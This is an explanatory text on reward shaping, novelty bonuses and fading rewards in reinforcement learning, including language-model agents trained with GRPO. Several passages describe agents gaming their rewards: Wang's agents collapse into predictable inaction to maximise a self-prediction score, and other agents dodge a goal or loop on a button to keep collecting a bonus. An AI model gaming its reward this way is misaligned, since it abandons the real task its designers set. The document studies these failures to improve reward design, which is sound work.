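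Designers can safely reward an agent for reaching useful states if the extra reward is the change in potential from one state to the next. In the three-state problem, an agent that stayed in the intermediate state would get this reward once, on arrival, and no more of it afterwards. Over a long run, the extra rewards would add up to no more than the difference between two potentials, so they would not affect the long-run average reward.

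The same reasoning explains a result from Knox and colleagues (2024), which Marklund and colleagues discuss. If an agent trains on the best policy's advantages as if they were rewards, the best policy stays the same. An action's advantage is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. This is the original reward plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V, the best policy's value function. The guarantee depends on V being accurate, though. In a set of episodic tasks, agents did badly when the learned reward only approximated these advantages.

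### The end of an episode

If the task ends after N steps, the cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the final state, and the agent can influence which state that is. Suppose the ring has an exit at A with a reward of 1 and an exit at C with no reward, and γ is 1. An agent at A should leave at once. But if it keeps the potential of its last square, it gets 1 by leaving from A and 2 by walking to C and leaving there. Forbes and colleagues describe a solution that Marek Grześ published in 2017, which is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The last step then subtracts the remaining potential, so leaving from C earns nothing.

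Ma and colleagues chose not to do this in ProCredit, their method for training agents on simulated apps. In one task, a user wants a wake-up alarm moved earlier and two other alarms turned off. Programs check these three changes to decide whether the agent has succeeded. ProCredit runs the checks after every turn, uses the fraction passed as the potential, and gives the agent half of any change in potential as reward. Each newly passed check is worth about 0.17. An agent that turns an alarm off, on and off again gets +0.17, −0.17 and +0.17, so it earns no more than if it had turned the alarm off once.

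One attempt at this task might only read the list of alarms, a second might forget one alarm, and a third might do everything. Ordinary GRPO gives them rewards of 0, 0 and 1, while ProCredit gives them 0, 0.33 and 1.5. If ProCredit subtracted the final potential at the end of each attempt, the totals would go back to 0, 0 and 1, and the agent would again learn nothing from a group in which every attempt failed. Among such groups in training, the attempts differed in progress in 55% of groups for the smallest model and 39% for the middle-sized one.

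Keeping the final potential weakens the guarantee. Every success still scores at least 1 more than any failure, and if some policy can always complete the task, the best policies are unchanged. If no policy can, the agent may give up a chance of success for partial completion. Suppose one plan succeeds 30% of the time and passes no checks when it fails, while another always passes 19 of 20 checks and never succeeds. The first has an expected score of 0.45 and the second 0.475, so training would favour the second.

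Ma and colleagues also tested whether it matters when the agent gets credit for progress. A control version gave each attempt the same total score as ProCredit but credited every turn equally. It completed 65.4%, 74.8% and 76.4% of the test tasks with the three model sizes, about 6, 3 and 2 points below ProCredit and not consistently better than GRPO. Crediting progress to the turn that produced it therefore seems to help, though the comparison isn't quite clean because ProCredit also counts the final outcome a second time in each turn's credit. Spreading each turn's progress reward over its tokens brought no further gains. Completion fell by 8 points for the smallest model and barely changed for the largest.

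ProCredit's advantage over other methods also shrank as the models grew. On the main test, it beat the best method that used only final outcomes by 4 points with the smallest model and by 0.2 points with the largest. Larger models fail less often, so progress rewards add less information.

### A head start that can mislead

If potential-based shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged, it can only help by making them easier to learn. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora showed that, for several common algorithms, an agent with the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimate of every action's value in each state s is higher by Φ(s). The potential is in effect a first guess about which states are good.

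The ideal potential is the true value of each state, as Ng and colleagues suggested. The best action then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so even an agent that considers only immediate reward (γ = 0) would choose correctly. But a designer who knew all these values would have little need to train an agent, so the potentials used in practice are rougher estimates.

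A poor guess does no lasting damage if training continues until the agent finds the best policy, but real training often stops earlier. Suppose the potential is based on the straight-line distance to a goal behind a wall. The agent will be drawn into the corner nearest the goal, and it must learn to accept a series of negative rewards on the way around the wall. If training ends before it learns this, it stays in the corner, even though the theorem still holds.

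The practical benefit can also be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with the usual kind on a humanoid robot. Potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but the results depended much less on the size of the rewards. This is useful because designers usually have to find the right size by trial and error.

### Potentials that change during training

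Designers may want to improve the potential during training, for example by using the critic's latest estimates. The shaping rewards still cancel if the system subtracts the same potential when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. Suppose square B has a potential of 1 when the agent arrives, and the designers lower it to 0 before the agent leaves. Subtracting the new value would leave the agent with an extra reward of 1, while subtracting the old value would leave it with none. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials can vary over time without changing the best policy if the system subtracts the old value.

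More ambitious schemes have proved less safe. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting other kinds of extra reward into potential-based ones, using a potential that varies with both the action and time. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this protects only the first action of an episode, and that later actions can be worse than the best available. Behboudian's group instead shrank the extra reward to zero during training, so the agent finishes on the original reward but also loses the guidance. Forbes and colleagues extended the theory to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, which covers many novelty bonuses.

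*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the extra reward changes during training. The classical guarantee covers fixed potentials, but in modern systems both the agent and its sources of guidance change. Researchers don't yet know how quickly the guidance can change before learning becomes unstable.

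### The dark room

The proof also assumes that the agent learns from the sum of its rewards. An agent that judges each step only by that step's reward doesn't account for rewards that cancel out. In the ring of four squares, it would judge two steps good and two bad, even though the rewards for a full lap sum to zero.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports how reward shaping can affect language model agents doing household tasks in a text world. The agents received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, the model also had to predict a few features of what it would see next, such as its location. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received a tenth of the change in this score. These extra rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, or 1% of the reward for success.

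Wang trained eleven agents with this reward and standard GRPO in the household world and a simulated shop, and all eleven collapsed. In the household world, the agents' predictions became perfect while their success rate fell to about zero. The name comes from an old puzzle: if the brain tries to minimise surprise, as some theories hold, why don't people sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens?

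The reward's potential was a score for the model's own predictions, so the agent could raise it by staying where everything was easy to predict. The reward only resembled potential-based shaping, because the 1999 theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state.

GRPO then magnified the problem. After comparing each reward with the group's average, it divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If every attempt fails, the only differences may come from the prediction reward. Let λ be the size of that reward, s the change in the prediction score, s̄ its average and σ its standard deviation. The advantage is then

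(λs − λs̄)/(λσ) = (s − s̄)/σ

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor λ, so making the reward smaller doesn't help. Wang tried values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 and found peak advantages of about 7 to 9 each time, compared with about 0.1 without that division. All of these runs collapsed. The software also treated each step as a separate sample with its own reward, so the small total for the episode didn't prevent this.

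Changing one ingredient at a time supports this explanation. The table shows results for the model with 4 billion parameters on 140 household tasks.

| Training method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| Standard GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| Prediction reward, leaving out groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |
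| No prediction reward and no division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the last row suggests that the prediction reward still did not help. Other learning algorithms handled the same reward. An agent trained with PPO showed no sign of collapse and solved 37.5% of tasks in checks during training. Most of these comparisons rely on a single training run, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family, so the exact percentages matter less than whether training collapsed.

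Wang also found that a collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, against 21%. It made fewer invalid moves than the healthy agent. The repetition earned no extra reward, because the agent's predictions were always perfect by then and their score had stopped changing. The agent stayed stuck in this behavior because none of its attempts succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. Removing the division at that point didn't help, and the agent failed every test over another 50 training steps.

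Another experiment replaced the prediction reward with random rewards that varied by the same amount. Success fell to 23%, but the agent did not get stuck. Magnified noise was therefore enough to disrupt learning, but the full collapse also required a reward the agent could influence.

ProCredit also divides by the standard deviation when it compares whole attempts. When every attempt in a group fails, the size of its progress reward cancels in the same way, and small differences in progress become large advantages. The result differs because the agent can raise the potential only by changing the apps so that more checks pass. Ma and colleagues cite Wang's experiments as a reason to measure progress from the environment rather than from the model's own predictions.

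## Novelty bonuses: rewards that disappear as the agent learns

A designer who adds a shaping reward has to know roughly what progress looks like. A designer who doesn't know can instead reward the agent for reaching anything unfamiliar. This novelty bonus shrinks as the agent learns, so an action that earns a lot early in training may earn almost nothing later, even though the environment hasn't changed.

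Researchers have often tested novelty bonuses on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, so an agent that acts at random rarely finds one.

### Counting visits

The simplest method counts the agent's visits to each state, N(s), and adds a bonus to the task's own reward:

reward = task reward + β/√N(s)

The number β sets the size of the bonus. Some researchers use β/N(s), which falls faster. The table shows both with β = 1.

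| Visit number | Bonus of 1/√N | Bonus of 1/N | Total collected so far at 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 18.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 198.5 |

A fading bonus can keep an agent returning to the same state for quite a long time. If the agent could earn 0.05 per step from the task elsewhere, a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state, would be the larger reward for about 400 visits, and a bonus of 1/N for about 20.

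Counting works poorly in large environments, where the agent rarely sees the same screen twice. Most counts therefore never rise above 1, and the bonus rarely falls. Pseudo-counts partly solve this by treating a screen as familiar if the agent has seen similar ones. Another solution bases the bonus on how badly a neural network predicts what the agent sees.

### Prediction error

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had a network predict the result of each action. It receives a summary of the current screen and the agent's action, and it predicts the summary of the next screen. The bonus is proportional to the squared error:

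bonus = (η/2) · ‖predicted summary − actual summary‖²

Here η is a scaling factor. The network then trains on the same example, so a similar event will produce a smaller error next time.

The summary matters because some things are unpredictable but irrelevant. If the network had to predict every pixel, leaves moving in a breeze would earn the agent a bonus forever. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained another network to infer the agent's action from two successive screens. The summary keeps what helps with this task, which excludes the movement of the leaves because the agent's actions don't affect it.

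To test this, they covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a maze from the shooting game Doom. The agent with the learned summary still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the maze without the noise. In a harder version, with the goal 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs and an agent without a bonus never did. There were only three runs of each method.

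They also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with the bonus as its only reward. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It received no direct reward for surviving, but an agent that dies early sees only the familiar start of the level, which earns little bonus.

### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replaced predicting the future with predicting another network's output. A network with fixed random parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the screens the agent has seen to predict those numbers, and its squared error is the bonus. The numbers are meaningless, but the second network predicts them well only for screens that resemble its training data. The same screen always gives the same numbers, so chance events can't keep the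 error high.

The agent's critic predicts the game's rewards and the novelty rewards separately, and the training system adds the two predictions. This lets the researchers end the game return when the game ends but carry the novelty return into the next game. If the novelty return also ended, an agent would lose all future novelty by dying, which could make it too cautious to attempt a difficult jump towards a secret room. Carrying over the game return would be risky because the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

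The two returns also have separate discount factors. Burda and colleagues got their best results with γ = 0.999 for the game's rewards and γ = 0.99 for novelty, which give effective horizons of 1,000 and 100 steps. Raising the game's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the novelty γ as well lowered it. One plausible reason is that a bonus hundreds of steps away may have shrunk by the time the agent learns to reach it. But when novelty was the only reward, agents with the longer horizon found more rooms.

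Agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. They rarely finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key opens one door, and the last two doors stand one behind the other, so the agent has to save two keys for them and leave two easier doors shut. Opening the easier doors gives an immediate reward, and the novelty bonus was too small to make saving the keys worthwhile.

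### When the bonus runs out

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with only the novelty bonus. These agents found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They picked up keys and opened doors along the way, which raised their game scores. But the scores did not stay high, because a novelty bonus is designed to fade as actions become familiar, and the agents then had no reason to repeat them.

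A shrinking reward is hard for the critic to predict. Suppose a room gives a bonus of 1/√N on the Nth visit, nothing else there earns reward, and the critic starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The critic underestimates the bonus for the first 11 visits and overestimates it after that. On the 20th visit it predicts 0.27 and the agent receives 0.22. The TD error is −0.05, so training makes visiting the room less likely even though its reward is still positive. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that a value function that doesn't depend on time can't be expected to settle when rewards keep changing.

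The policy therefore has to learn how to reach a new place before the bonus there disappears, because that place may lead to others. When Burda and colleagues collected experience from more copies of the game at once, they limited how much of it the prediction network trained on, so that the bonus faded at the same rate as with fewer copies. The policy could then learn from more examples while the bonus lasted, and scores improved. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) calls the bonus's disappearance a serious drawback of the method.

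An agent may also abandon a promising area, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call detachment in *Go-Explore*. They describe novelty as a resource that the agent consumes. In their example, an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze by chance and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers large bonuses, but the agent has used up the ones on the way there. Training on new experience may also have overwritten what its network learned about the route.

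Discounting makes this worse. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 that lies 300 familiar steps away is worth only 0.05 at the start, even if the critic still predicts the bonus perfectly.

One remedy is to let the bonus recover. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes Dyna-Q+, an agent from 1990 whose bonus for a state grew with the time since the agent last visited it. This is useful if the environment changes, because the agent goes back to old states and can discover what is different. But Ecoffet and colleagues warn that an agent whose bonuses slowly return may repeat the same fruitless cycle indefinitely.

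Their own method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the different situations the agent has reached, with a way to get back to each. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous record. A later version, described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), beat the average human on all eleven of the hardest Atari games that the researchers selected.

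This is only indirect evidence that detachment had held back earlier agents, because Go-Explore also restores saved game states and so doesn't have to repeat a long and precise sequence of moves. In a simulated robot task, an agent with a count bonus found no reward in a billion frames, even though it used the same state description as Go-Explore. The researchers attributed that failure mainly to derailment, in which random exploratory moves stop an agent from returning to a place it has already found.

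Dangerous situations can stay novel to an agent for longer than safe ones. Burda and colleagues noticed that their agents, after collecting all the game rewards they could reliably get, often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that dangerous positions are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. The bonus measures novelty, not danger, although the agent might look as if it likes risk.

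### The noisy television

Other bonuses fail because they never fade. In the standard thought experiment, an agent that earns reward for prediction errors finds a television showing random noise. The agent can watch forever, because no amount of training makes the next picture predictable. Like the button in the room with the prize, the television gives the same reward again and again.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports an experiment with a television in a simulated maze. The agent had an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. One of the two kinds of agent tested used summaries like those of Pathak and colleagues. These summaries filter out leaves in a breeze, but training favors keeping the television's picture because a new picture reveals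 that the agent changed the channel.

The problem can also arise without a television. The version of Montezuma's Revenge that Burda and colleagues used sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. When they gave an agent a bonus for failing to predict the next screen, it moved back and forth between two rooms. The random repeats made it impossible to predict whether a step near the boundary would take the agent across. This agent averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for agents with the random-network bonus.

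A different solution is to reward learning progress, meaning improvement in prediction. If the error on a learnable event falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, the agent earns 0.3 and then 0.2. If the error on the television stays at 0.8, the agent earns nothing. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that such an agent avoids both what it can already predict and what it can't learn to predict. Progress is hard to measure with large networks, though. Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure it in 2017, and Burda and colleagues thought the existing methods required too much computation to use at scale.

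### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

An agent can count visits over all of training or reset the count each episode. Suppose the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a room. If the count covers all of training, the bonus for the room next to the start falls to about 0.01 after 10,000 episodes. If the count resets, the first visit in every episode earns a bonus of 1. The agent then keeps earning rewards along familiar routes, which makes detachment less likely. But because this bonus never disappears, it can permanently favour an agent that tours the rooms over one that heads straight for the goal.

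*Never Give Up* (2020) combines episodic and lifetime novelty. The episodic part compares the current state with a memory of the states visited in the same episode. The lifetime part is the error from random network distillation. The method multiplies the two, so a room that is new in this episode but familiar from many earlier ones gives a smaller bonus than a room the agent has never seen. The episodic part changes as soon as the agent adds a state to memory, while the lifetime part changes slowly through training.

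Never Give Up also trains several policies that weigh exploration against the game's rewards differently. Its successor, Agent57, adds a controller that chooses among such policies, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), so the agent can shift between exploring and collecting known rewards. In 2020 Agent57 and Go-Explore both passed average human scores across the Atari benchmark. The two systems played under different conditions, so their scores don't show which approach to novelty was better.

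Episodic memory can also help with the noisy television problem. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), a state counts as novel only if it takes more than a few steps to reach from the states in memory. Firing a gun or changing the channel may transform the screen, but the new screen is only one step from the old one, so the agent gets no bonus.

An agent should remember what it learns for as long as that knowledge stays useful. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) designed a task in which an invisible goal stays in the same place for 200 episodes. The agent should search new places until it finds the goal, then go straight there in later episodes. A bonus based only on the current episode can't support this, because it doesn't reflect where the agent looked in earlier episodes. The researchers trained a network to produce the bonus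 from the agent's whole history, and found that it could learn to encourage both searching for the goal and returning to it.

### Rewarding an increase in knowledge

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats all such bonuses as a form of reward shaping. In its framework, the agent's state includes its position and everything it has observed so far. A state can therefore be valuable because the agent is in a good place or because it has learned something that will help it get more reward later. Watching a noisy television adds plenty of information, but that information has no value if it can't raise the agent's return. Searching an empty corridor is valuable because it leaves fewer places to search.

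This lets them extend potential-based shaping, which pays for the change in a score attached to states. If φ(h) is a score for the agent's whole history h, the extra reward is

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Lidayan and colleagues prove that an extra reward of this form never changes which learning strategy is best, and that any other form can change it in some problem. This result applies to meta-learning, where training searches for a good way of learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training searches for a policy to use in one environment, and a policy could still gain from ending an episode with a high potential, as in the ring with two exits. They therefore also require that φ never falls and that it has an upper limit. Under these conditions φ must eventually almost stop rising. From some point in training, no policy can gain more than a tiny amount by raising φ, so the policy with the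 highest shaped return is also almost the best for the real task.

They illustrate this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 every time the agent pulls it. The potential is the number of different levers tried so far, and γ is 0.9. After the agent has tried 50 levers, the extra reward is 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 for pulling a new lever and 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 for pulling an old one, so the agent has a reason to try new levers. After it has tried all 100, the extra reward is −10 for every pull and no longer favours any lever. In the experiment, the agent tried more levers than it did without the bonus and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. Another agent got a bonus for varying its last ten pulls. This bonus never ran out, and the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and useless ones.

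A larger test used Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to reverse up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Each step costs 1 until the car reaches the goal. The researchers tried three extra rewards based on how far the car was from the bottom of the valley:

| What earned the extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| The current distance | The car avoided the goal to keep collecting |
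| The change in the current distance | The car learned no faster than without a bonus |
| The change in the greatest distance so far | The car learned to reach the goal sooner |

The second version may have failed because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back, which it had to do to gain speed. The greatest distance so far never decreases and cannot exceed the width of the valley, so it meets both of the theorem's conditions.

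Prediction error doesn't meet these conditions because it can go up and down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing it with two rewards. The first is ordinary potential-based shaping that attracts the agent to places a fixed model predicts badly. The second rewards any increase in the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching television can't raise that accuracy forever, and the first reward gives the agent nothing for staying in front of it.

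The theorem doesn't say how long the agent must train before the protection takes effect, and an agent could exploit the bonus until then.

### Repaying the bonus

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues had taken a more direct approach, potential-based intrinsic motivation. The agent collects novelty bonuses as usual, but at the last step of the episode it has to pay them all back. If Fₙ is the bonus at step n of an episode with N steps, the reward at the last step is

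−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_N₋₂/γ)

The divisions make each repayment cancel the original bonus after discounting. The discounted total of bonuses and repayments is therefore zero whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions, which holds for counts and prediction errors.

The repayment is deliberately delayed so that the agent takes a long time to learn that the bonuses are worthless overall, and it explores in the meantime. An agent that immediately understood the repayment would have no reason to seek novelty. But if the bonuses are usually positive, every episode ends with a large penalty, and the agent may learn that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad. Forbes and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the average bonus at every step.

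The test used a small grid in which the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The bonus depended on visits within the episode. With the largest bonus tested, the agent with repayment learned the task in 1.3 million steps and then took 51 steps per episode. The agent with the ordinary bonus needed 6.1 million steps to learn the task and then took 62 per episode, because detours to unvisited squares still earned reward. Without a bonus, the agent never learned the task. When the bonus was small, the ordinary version learned slightly faster than the one with repayment.

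At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 requires a penalty of 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that such large penalties stopped agents from learning anything in a longer game, Montezuma's Revenge. They ran each version only once, but the size of the penalties makes the result easy to believe. Cancelling each bonus one step later worked better, although the agents still scored less than with the ordinary random-network bonus.

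Their alternative corrects the bonus only when it would change the agent's choice. The critic estimates an action's game return and novelty return separately. If the action is worse than average for the game but novelty would make it look worthwhile, the system lowers the bonus until the action no longer looks worthwhile. A version that phased in this correction scored higher than the ordinary bonus over 20 runs each. However, the guarantee depends on accurate estimates, and early in training the critic has little information about rewards the agent has never reached. Phasing in the correction gives the critic time to improve.

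Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling bonuses at the end of an episode when those bonuses reflect what the agent has learned, because that knowledge stays useful in the next episode.

### After the bonus is gone

Pathak and colleagues tested whether an agent keeps exploring after its novelty bonus has gone by moving their Mario agent from the first level to two later ones. They compared running the policy unchanged, continuing its training with the bonus, and training a new agent for the same number of steps. The table gives the average distance each agent covered.

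| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 policy, unchanged | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1 policy, trained further with the bonus | 466 | 98 |
| New agent trained with the bonus | 400 | 12 |

On level 3, the unchanged policy travelled much farther than a new agent, even though no bonus was guiding it any more. The agent's habits did not carry over to level 2, which takes place at night and looks very different, until it had trained there.

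During further training on level 3, the agent reached a point it couldn't get past. Everything before that point became familiar, and the bonus fell almost to zero. The policy then slowly deteriorated, which the researchers compare loosely to boredom. Part of the reason may be that the critic still predicted larger bonuses, so the TD errors were negative and training discouraged the moves that had once led to novelty.

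Forbes, Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline on Montezuma's Revenge when they reduced the bonus steadily to zero over the first half of training, much as Behboudian's group had proposed. The agent did well at first, but as the bonus approached zero, its score dropped quickly and never recovered, even though the agent could still earn the game's rewards. Removing a bonus can therefore make the agent lose the behaviour it needs to reach those rewards.

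Exploratory habits seem more likely to last if the agent stops training, or if the task starts to reward them. In the Doom maze, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on one map with only the bonus, then on another map with a reward for reaching the goal. This agent learned faster than one that started from scratch with both rewards.

### Language models

A language model rarely writes the same long reply twice, so a count of exact replies would nearly always be 1. The bonus would barely fade, and the model could keep earning it by changing a few words. Designers would need to count something coarser, such as the final answer to a problem or the pages an agent has opened. Even then, an unfamiliar wrong answer would earn a larger bonus than a familiar one, whether or not it brought the model closer to a solution. Hua and colleagues' exploration reward partly avoids this by estimating how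 useful an observation is.

GRPO can also prevent a bonus from fading because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is why shrinking Wang's prediction reward made no difference. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a problem. Four match an answer it has given 100 times before, and four match one it has given 10,000 times. With a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the answer has been given, the bonuses are about 0.1 and 0.01. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. When both counts have grown a hundredfold, the bonuses are a tenth as large, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. Without that division, the bonus would fade as intended.

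The results from games suggest that the timing of further training matters for language models too. Like the unchanged Mario policy, a model whose parameters stay fixed after release may keep exploratory habits that no bonus rewards any longer. If developers keep training it without the bonus, those habits may fade unless the new tasks also reward exploration, as LaMer does by counting the rewards of later attempts.

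## Rewards that fade with use

A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent learns. Other rewards shrink because the agent collects them, like berries on a bush, and some grow back when the agent leaves them alone. The drop in reward caused by collecting it is called satiation. Satiation can stop an agent from repeating an action forever, but if the reward recovers, the agent may learn to keep coming back.

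### A button that wears out

In the room with the button and the prize, pressing forever is worth 50 at γ = 0.99 and walking to the prize is worth 9.7, so the agent never leaves the button. If each press instead gives half as much reward as the last (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on), pressing forever is worth only about 1.

The agent's best plan is still to press three times and then leave, which gives a return of 10.28. Delaying the walk by one step multiplies the prize's value by 0.99, reducing it by about 0.097. Each of the first three presses gives more reward than that, but the fourth gives only 0.0625.

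| γ | Best plan with the steady button | Cost of waiting one step | Best plan with the fading button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Press forever | 0.189 | Press twice, then leave |
| 0.9 | Leave at once | 0.729 | Leave at once |
| 0.95 | Press forever | 0.429 | Press once, then leave |
| 0.99 | Press forever | 0.097 | Press three times, then leave |
| 0.999 | Press forever | 0.010 | Press six times, then leave |

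Fading rewards lead both the very impatient agent and the very patient ones to the prize. At γ = 1, however, delay doesn't reduce the prize's value, so one more press always adds a little to the total and there is no best moment to leave.

How long the agent stays also depends on how fast the reward falls. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.5/N on the Nth press keeps the agent there for five presses, and 0.5/√N keeps it there for 26. If the reward never falls below 0.1, the agent stays forever, because 0.1 at every step is worth 10 after discounting, slightly more than the prize.

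### A button that recovers

Now suppose that each step of rest doubles the button's reward, up to the original 0.5. The agent can press, wait one step and press again, earning 0.5 every second step. This is worth about 25 at γ = 0.99, so the best plan is to keep alternating and never fetch the prize. An observer might mistake the pauses for a loss of interest.

Cycling stops being the best plan if the reward recovers too slowly. Suppose a pressed button gives no reward until it has been left unpressed for a fixed number of steps, and then gives 0.5 again. Cycling is best when recovery takes up to four steps, but if it takes five or more, the agent should press once and leave. A designer who relies on satiation to make an agent leave therefore has to know how fast the reward recovers as well as how fast it falls.

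### Remembering past use

To press three times and then leave, the agent has to know how many times it has pressed. If the fading button always looks the same and the agent has no memory, it has to use the same probabilities of pressing and leaving at every step. It gets a return of about 1 if it always presses and 9.70 if it leaves at once. Its best policy is to press with a probability of about 0.72 at each step, which gives an expected return of 10.02.

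A counter on the button, a dial showing its current reward, or a memory of recent presses would solve the problem. If the reward recovers while the button is not being pressed, the agent also needs some record of the time since the last press.

### Choosing among fading sources

Researchers study the simplest choices of this kind as bandit problems, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several machines, or arms, and each pick earns a payoff. In the standard version, an arm's average payoff never changes. In a "rotting" bandit, which Levine, Crammer and Mannor studied in 2017, the average payoff falls as the agent keeps picking that arm.

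A rotting bandit is easy to solve if the agent knows the rewards. Suppose one arm gives 10, 5 and 2 on successive uses and another gives 7, 6 and 5. Always taking the larger reward available yields 10, 7, 6 and 5 over four picks, and no other order yields a higher total. The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know the rewards, because an arm's last reward may be higher than its next one.

An agent can earn more from a recovering arm by waiting to use it. Suppose one arm always pays 4. Another pays nothing if the agent used it on the previous step, 5 after one step of rest and 12 after two. An agent that always takes the larger payoff soon alternates between 4 and 5, for an average of 4.5. If it instead uses the steady arm twice between visits to the other, it earns 4, 4 and 12, for an average of about 6.7. To do this, the agent has to learn to pass up the 5 and wait for the 12.

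A reward can also fall because the agent has collected something similar elsewhere. A drone that photographs a field gains little from a second picture that overlaps the first. Submodular reinforcement learning, which Prajapat and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a single score F to the whole set of places on the agent's path. F has diminishing returns: if A is part of a larger set B, and x is a place in neither, then

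F(A with x) − F(A) ≥ F(B with x) − F(B)

A second lap of the same loop adds nothing to F, so the agent has no incentive to repeat it. But the value of each place now depends on which places the agent has already visited. With 50 places there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets of visited places, too many to treat as separate states. Prajapat and colleagues proved that even finding a path close to the best is hard in general. Their practical method rewards the agent at each step for what that step adds to F.

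### Reward as the relief of a need

Animals' rewards fade for a more basic reason: a meal is worth less to an animal that has just eaten. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the meeting of a bodily need. The body has a set point, such as a healthy level of blood sugar, and the drive D measures how far the body is from it. The reward is the fall in the drive:

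r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food, has 6, and gets 2 from each meal. If its drive is the square of the shortfall or excess, three meals take the drive from 16 to 4, then to 0, then to 4. The reward for each meal is the drop in drive, so the meals give rewards of 12, 4 and −4. The reward changes because the animal's state does, even though the food is the same each time. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies this idea to dopamine neurons, whose response to salt depends on whether the animal lacks sodium.

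An agent like this might seem to gain by starving itself in order to enjoy its next meal. Adding up the rewards shows why it doesn't:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so if γ is below 1, it can increase its return only by keeping its later drives low. As *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) explains, Keramati and Gutkin showed that maximising discounted reward is therefore the same as minimising discounted drive. An agent that lets its drive rise from 0 to 16 and then eats first loses 16 in reward, and the 16 it gets back later counts for less.

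The formula closely resembles potential-based shaping with a potential of −D, but it leaves out the γ in front of the new potential. In the ring of four squares, leaving out γ created an unwanted reward for staying in good states. Here, the designer wants the agent to stay in a good state. The agent still learns a cycle, but it is the intended one of eating and stopping, because the body uses up its food.

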